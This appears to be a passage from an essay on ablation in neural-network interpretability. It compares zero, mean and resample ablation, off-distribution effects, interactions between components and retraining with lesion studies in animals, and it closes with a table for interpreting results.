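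In other experiments the choice of ablation method made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered the score by 40.6 per cent and mean ablation by 36.3 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of questions. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the MLP in the first layer of GPT-2 small ranked first among 24 groups of components for recalling facts, whether the researchers used zeros, means or values from another prompt. Different methods are more likely to identify the same outstanding component than to rank thousands of units in the same order, which may be why GPT-2 gave consistent results here but not in the grammar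 experiment.

Researchers also ablate everything outside a chosen set of components to test whether that set can do the task alone. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that results of this test varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation in two small Llama models. The larger model kept about 70 per cent of its accuracy when all heads outside a comparison set were set to zero, yet removing the comparison set lowered its accuracy by less than 6 per cent. The researchers suggest that other heads could do the same work, or that setting the other heads to zero had removed some that were interfering.

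*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared replacement values for damaged weights rather than outputs. Replacing the weights with the average of the whole weight matrix had almost the same effect as replacing them with zeros, because that average was close to zero. Using the average of each row or column changed the model's generated text more. So whether zero is a harmless or a bad replacement can depend on which quantity in the network it replaces.

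*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these methods on one scale. The method records the component's activity on two inputs that call for opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its value for the current input, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. The dose is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the replacement value, m is the halfway point and Δ is the other input's value minus the current one's.

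In the toy network, mean ablation and zero ablation do very different things, though both can be thought of as "removing A". For a plural subject, m is 2 and Δ is 1.7 − 2.3 = −0.6. Mean ablation is a dose of 0, so it removes only the signal. Zero ablation is a dose of about −6.7, nearly seven times as far from the halfway point as any value A normally takes. For a singular subject, zero ablation is a dose of about +6.7, which greatly exaggerates the signal in the correct direction.

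Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true. One or two units in each model accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Zero and mean ablation of such a unit amounted to different doses on different prompts. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution of most of the later components they examined changed roughly linearly with the dose. Below −1, the response flattened out. We therefore can't infer from an extreme dose how the network responds to ordinary changes in the component, and researchers who report only "zero ablation" leave out how extreme the dose was.

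### Activity that the network never met in training

A second problem is that an ablation can push the network off-distribution, into internal states that never occurred in training. The later layers weren't trained on these states, so what they do there may have little to do with how they normally work. In the toy network, if x always lies between 0 and 1 and A always outputs 2, the sum inside B is never negative, but zero ablation always makes it negative.

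Mean ablation can cause the same problem. For example, a component that outputs 4 on half of its inputs and 0 on the other half has a mean output of 2, which it never produces.

Resample ablation always inserts a value that the component has actually produced, but the combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose the joint activity of two units always falls within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One input gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

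They also measured the shift in real networks for three common methods, including one that adds the average difference in activity between two kinds of input. With each method, the altered activity was further from natural activity than samples of natural activity were from one another. They stress that this shift alone doesn't make a conclusion wrong, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part.

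An intervention on a network can produce the expected answer through a route that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues showed this with a network of three hidden units that classifies an input as A when the units' total output is above zero. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and natural inputs of class B activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to an input of class B to make the network classify it as A. It did, with a total of 0.5, but all of that output came from the third unit.

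Makelov and colleagues had described a similar case in 2023, and Wu and colleagues had disputed how often such cases arise. In a real network, nobody knows the true route in advance, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra routes in four models (GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B). The planted routes stayed silent on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, and they could switch the routes off to see which interventions depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, the obvious safeguard of checking whether the inserted activity looked unnatural failed. On prompts that called for "he" or "she", two standard measures of this did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had worked through a planted route.

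A check on later layers did better. Liu and Chen held every downstream unit within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the planted route drove individual units outside their usual ranges, but poorly, and in the larger models sometimes worse than chance, when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Similarly, in the finch experiments, the dye at Nif could show where the drug went, but only the recordings in HVC showed the disturbance.

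In tests on unaltered models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on units with out-of-range values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one method of searching for a direction to alter, which deliberately avoided the directions known to carry the signal, when the task was choosing between singular and plural verbs. All these interventions were meant to produce a particular answer, so the figures don't measure how often an ablation breaks a task for the wrong reason. The true rates in GPT-2 and Pythia could also be higher, because the check misses unusual combinations of normal values.

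### Importance scores that depend on other components

A component's effect depends on what the other components are doing, but researchers often rank components as if each had its own importance, based on how much the output changes when they patch it.

In the toy network, say one input gives A = 2.3 and x = 0.6, with an output of 0.9, and another gives A = 1.7 and x = 0, with an output of 0. Putting the second input's A into the first run lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so A seems to contribute 0.6. Putting the first input's A into the second run raises the output from 0 to 0.3, so A seems to contribute 0.3. The two scores differ because B's floor hides part of A's effect when x is small.

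*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the interaction and measures it in GPT-2 small. The model's task is to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An earlier study had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task.

One of the main heads in that circuit, the ninth in layer 9 by the researchers' numbering, illustrates the problem. Putting its normal output into a run on a prompt with unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Replacing its output in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth largest effect. The figures differ because the first measures what the head can add when the other heads have no useful information, while the second measures what the model loses without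 it when the others are working.

How closely the two ways of scoring heads agree depends heavily on the choice of the second prompt. On singular and plural verbs, where the two prompts differ by a single word, they ranked the heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). But on the names task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the patched activity gets closer to the original, and disappears if the later layers respond linearly.

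Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model choose the right name when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong one when the circuit was ablated, so ablating them too partly restored the logit difference. The cells that escaped the light may have done similar harm in the mice that could not recover while their auditory cortex was silenced.

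Other heads can also compensate for a missing one within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. On the names task, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating three main heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such compensation often comes from components that were already opposing the main ones, and that this opposition is no longer needed once a main component is removed.

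Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, even without any repair. Suppose two components add to a score, and the network answers "yes" if the total is above zero. On one input each adds 3, and on another each adds −1. The totals are 6 and −2, so the answers are "yes" and "no". Ablating either component by setting it to zero leaves totals of 3 and −1, so both answers stay the same and each component looks unnecessary. But patching either component, by copying its 3 into the second run, gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is enough to turn "no" into "yes".

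Khemais proves the general rule for an idealised network in which contributions add. Patching a component measures how much its contribution differs between two inputs, while zeroing it measures the size of its contribution on one input. Neither figure limits the other. In the first version of the toy network, A's difference is 0 and its size is 2, so patching A has no effect but zeroing it causes a severe failure. Khemais has tested the predictions on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and one apparently clean result from the first 14 ablations disappeared when he added 25 more.

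### Where the comparison with brains fails

The mismatch in animals depends on time. A finch that has lost Nif sings badly at first and normally within days. A trained network's weights don't change while it runs, so ablating a component has the same effect on a given input on the thousandth run as on the first. Setting a component's output to zero also has the same effect as deleting the weights that produce it, whereas silencing a brain area and destroying it have different effects. A language model can adjust to earlier text within a prompt, but the adjustment is lost when the prompt ends. An ablated network is therefore comparable to an animal in the first minutes after a lesion, however long we wait.

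This matters for studies that use damaged networks as models of patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models that process both images and text and compared their errors with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Adding noise to a model matched the patients' errors better than setting weights to zero did. The results also depended less on which units were damaged, varying by 5.3 per cent with noise and 23.6 per cent with zeroed weights. But researchers usually see patients after their brains have had time to adapt, and these networks had no such time. Even when the errors match well, the comparison might be between a network just after injury and patients at a later stage.

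Ablation in an artificial network is also far more precise than any manipulation possible in a brain. A researcher can change one number and leave billions of others alone. There is no drug to spread, no light to scatter and no risk of cutting passing axons. This removes spread as an explanation, but it does not prevent off-target effects.

The precision can even make things worse in one respect, because a component in an artificial network may never have produced an output near zero. Many neurons are silent some of the time, so the cells they connect to have already operated without their input. But a whole brain area rarely goes silent at once, so muscimol also puts the animal's brain in a state it has seldom or never been in.

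In an artificial network, a researcher can read the activity of every downstream unit and run each of thousands of inputs with and without the ablation, whereas Otchy and colleagues could record only the combined spikes of many unidentified neurons in one HVC. The tests that are hardest in animals are also among the easiest in networks. Mean ablation replaces a lost input with a steady one, which nobody has yet done for Nif. Resample ablation replays the component's activity from an unrelated moment. These tests let researchers separate permissive from instructive roles much more directly than they can in a brain.

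### Retraining as the counterpart of a lesion

To imitate an animal tested weeks after a lesion, a researcher can permanently ablate a component, train the rest of the network, and then test it again. In the toy network, the training could change only B's offset, from −2 to 0.

Ordinary training might not make this change, though. It uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. With A at zero and x at 0.6, the sum inside B is −1.4, so a tiny change in the offset still leaves the output at 0. Gradient descent therefore leaves the offset unchanged unless some training inputs are above 2. At x = 2.5, for instance, B outputs 0.5 instead of 2.5, and raising the offset reduces the error. In the HVC model, by contrast, silence made a neuron easier to excite. A network could thus fail to recover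 from a disturbance that a brain would correct without any practice.

Retraining may also create the opposite problem by teaching the network the function anew. Suppose that the toy network has a third component, C, which also registers whether the subject is plural, and that B has a connection to C with a weight of zero. Retraining could strengthen this connection until B again outputs 0.9 for plural subjects and 0.3 for singular ones. Someone who saw only the recovered network might conclude that A had never mattered, although A supplied the signal in the original. This is the compensation explanation from the animal experiments, and it is a stronger objection here because gradient descent pushes the network directly towards the correct answers.

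I suggest four ways to reduce this problem, none of which is established practice for this purpose. The first is to let only the offsets change during retraining. In the toy network, this makes up for the loss of A if A's output was constant, but not if A carried a signal. The result is less conclusive in a large network, where thousands of offsets help determine which units are active and together might create a new route.

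The second is to retrain on material that doesn't include the task, just as experimenters kept rats away from the lever. If the ability returns, the network is unlikely to have relearned it. This would work for a narrow skill such as arithmetic, which a researcher can filter out of the training text, but not for verb agreement, which appears in almost every English sentence.

Third, a researcher could count how many examples the ablated network needs to recover, and compare this with the number a similar network needs to learn the task for the first time. Recovery after a few examples would suggest that most of the skill had survived. By contrast, rats that lost their lever skill to the drug ZIP needed roughly as many trials to relearn it as new learners needed to learn it.

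The fourth is to restore A after retraining, as in the last stage of Quintana and colleagues' experiment on mouse vision. If B's offset has moved to 0 and A outputs 2 again, B gives 2.6 instead of 0.6. A network that does worse when its missing part returns has adjusted to the absence. Inspecting the weights would then show whether only B's offset had changed or B had started to use C.

### What a deficit after ablation allows us to claim

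An ablation directly shows only how much worse the behaviour became when a component's output was replaced with a particular value, in one network and on one set of inputs. A researcher can infer that something downstream depends on the output not taking that value, but not that the component stores or computes what the task requires.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers always state which inputs and interventions a score averages over, because changing either changes the claim. Swapping a tenth of a network's internal variables and swapping half of them are different tests, even if both scores are called "fidelity". By the paper's formula, estimating a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 738 tests, if the researcher fixes that number in advance and doesn't stop early when the result looks good.

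A deficit should also be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, then ablated each circuit and tested all six tasks. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP units were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they had few units in common across examples of the same task.

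These results come from zero ablation, but the conclusions held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Ablating a component that every task needs will break whichever task a researcher is studying.

The table gives my own suggestions for interpreting different combinations of results. They assume the researcher has also checked other tasks and a random set of components of the same size.

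| Result | What I would conclude | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation breaks the task, but mean and resample ablation do not | Later components rely on this component's usual level of output | Other components may have compensated for the lost signal |
| Mean ablation breaks the task | The task depends on some variation in the component's output, or the mean is a value it never takes | The variation may have nothing to do with the task |
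| A patch from an input that differs only in the relevant respect changes the answer to match | The component's activity carries that information, and later components can use it | The patch may have worked through a route that natural inputs don't use |
| Ablation breaks the task, and retraining only the offsets restores it | The component's contribution was mostly a steady input | The new offsets may have opened up another route |
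| Ablation breaks the task, and only full retraining restores it | The component supplied something that the network could learn to get elsewhere | Training may have been too short or too limited to adjust the offsets |
| No kind of ablation breaks the task | The network can do the task without the component on these inputs | A backup may have taken over in the same run |

Zero ablation is still the right test for some purposes, such as deciding whether to delete a head to make a network smaller. An engineer needs to know what happens when the head contributes nothing, which zero ablation measures exactly. If the deletion breaks the network, the engineer can try adding the head's average output to a later offset. That change would make A unnecessary in the first version of the toy network, but in the second version it would leave B unable to tell plural from singular.
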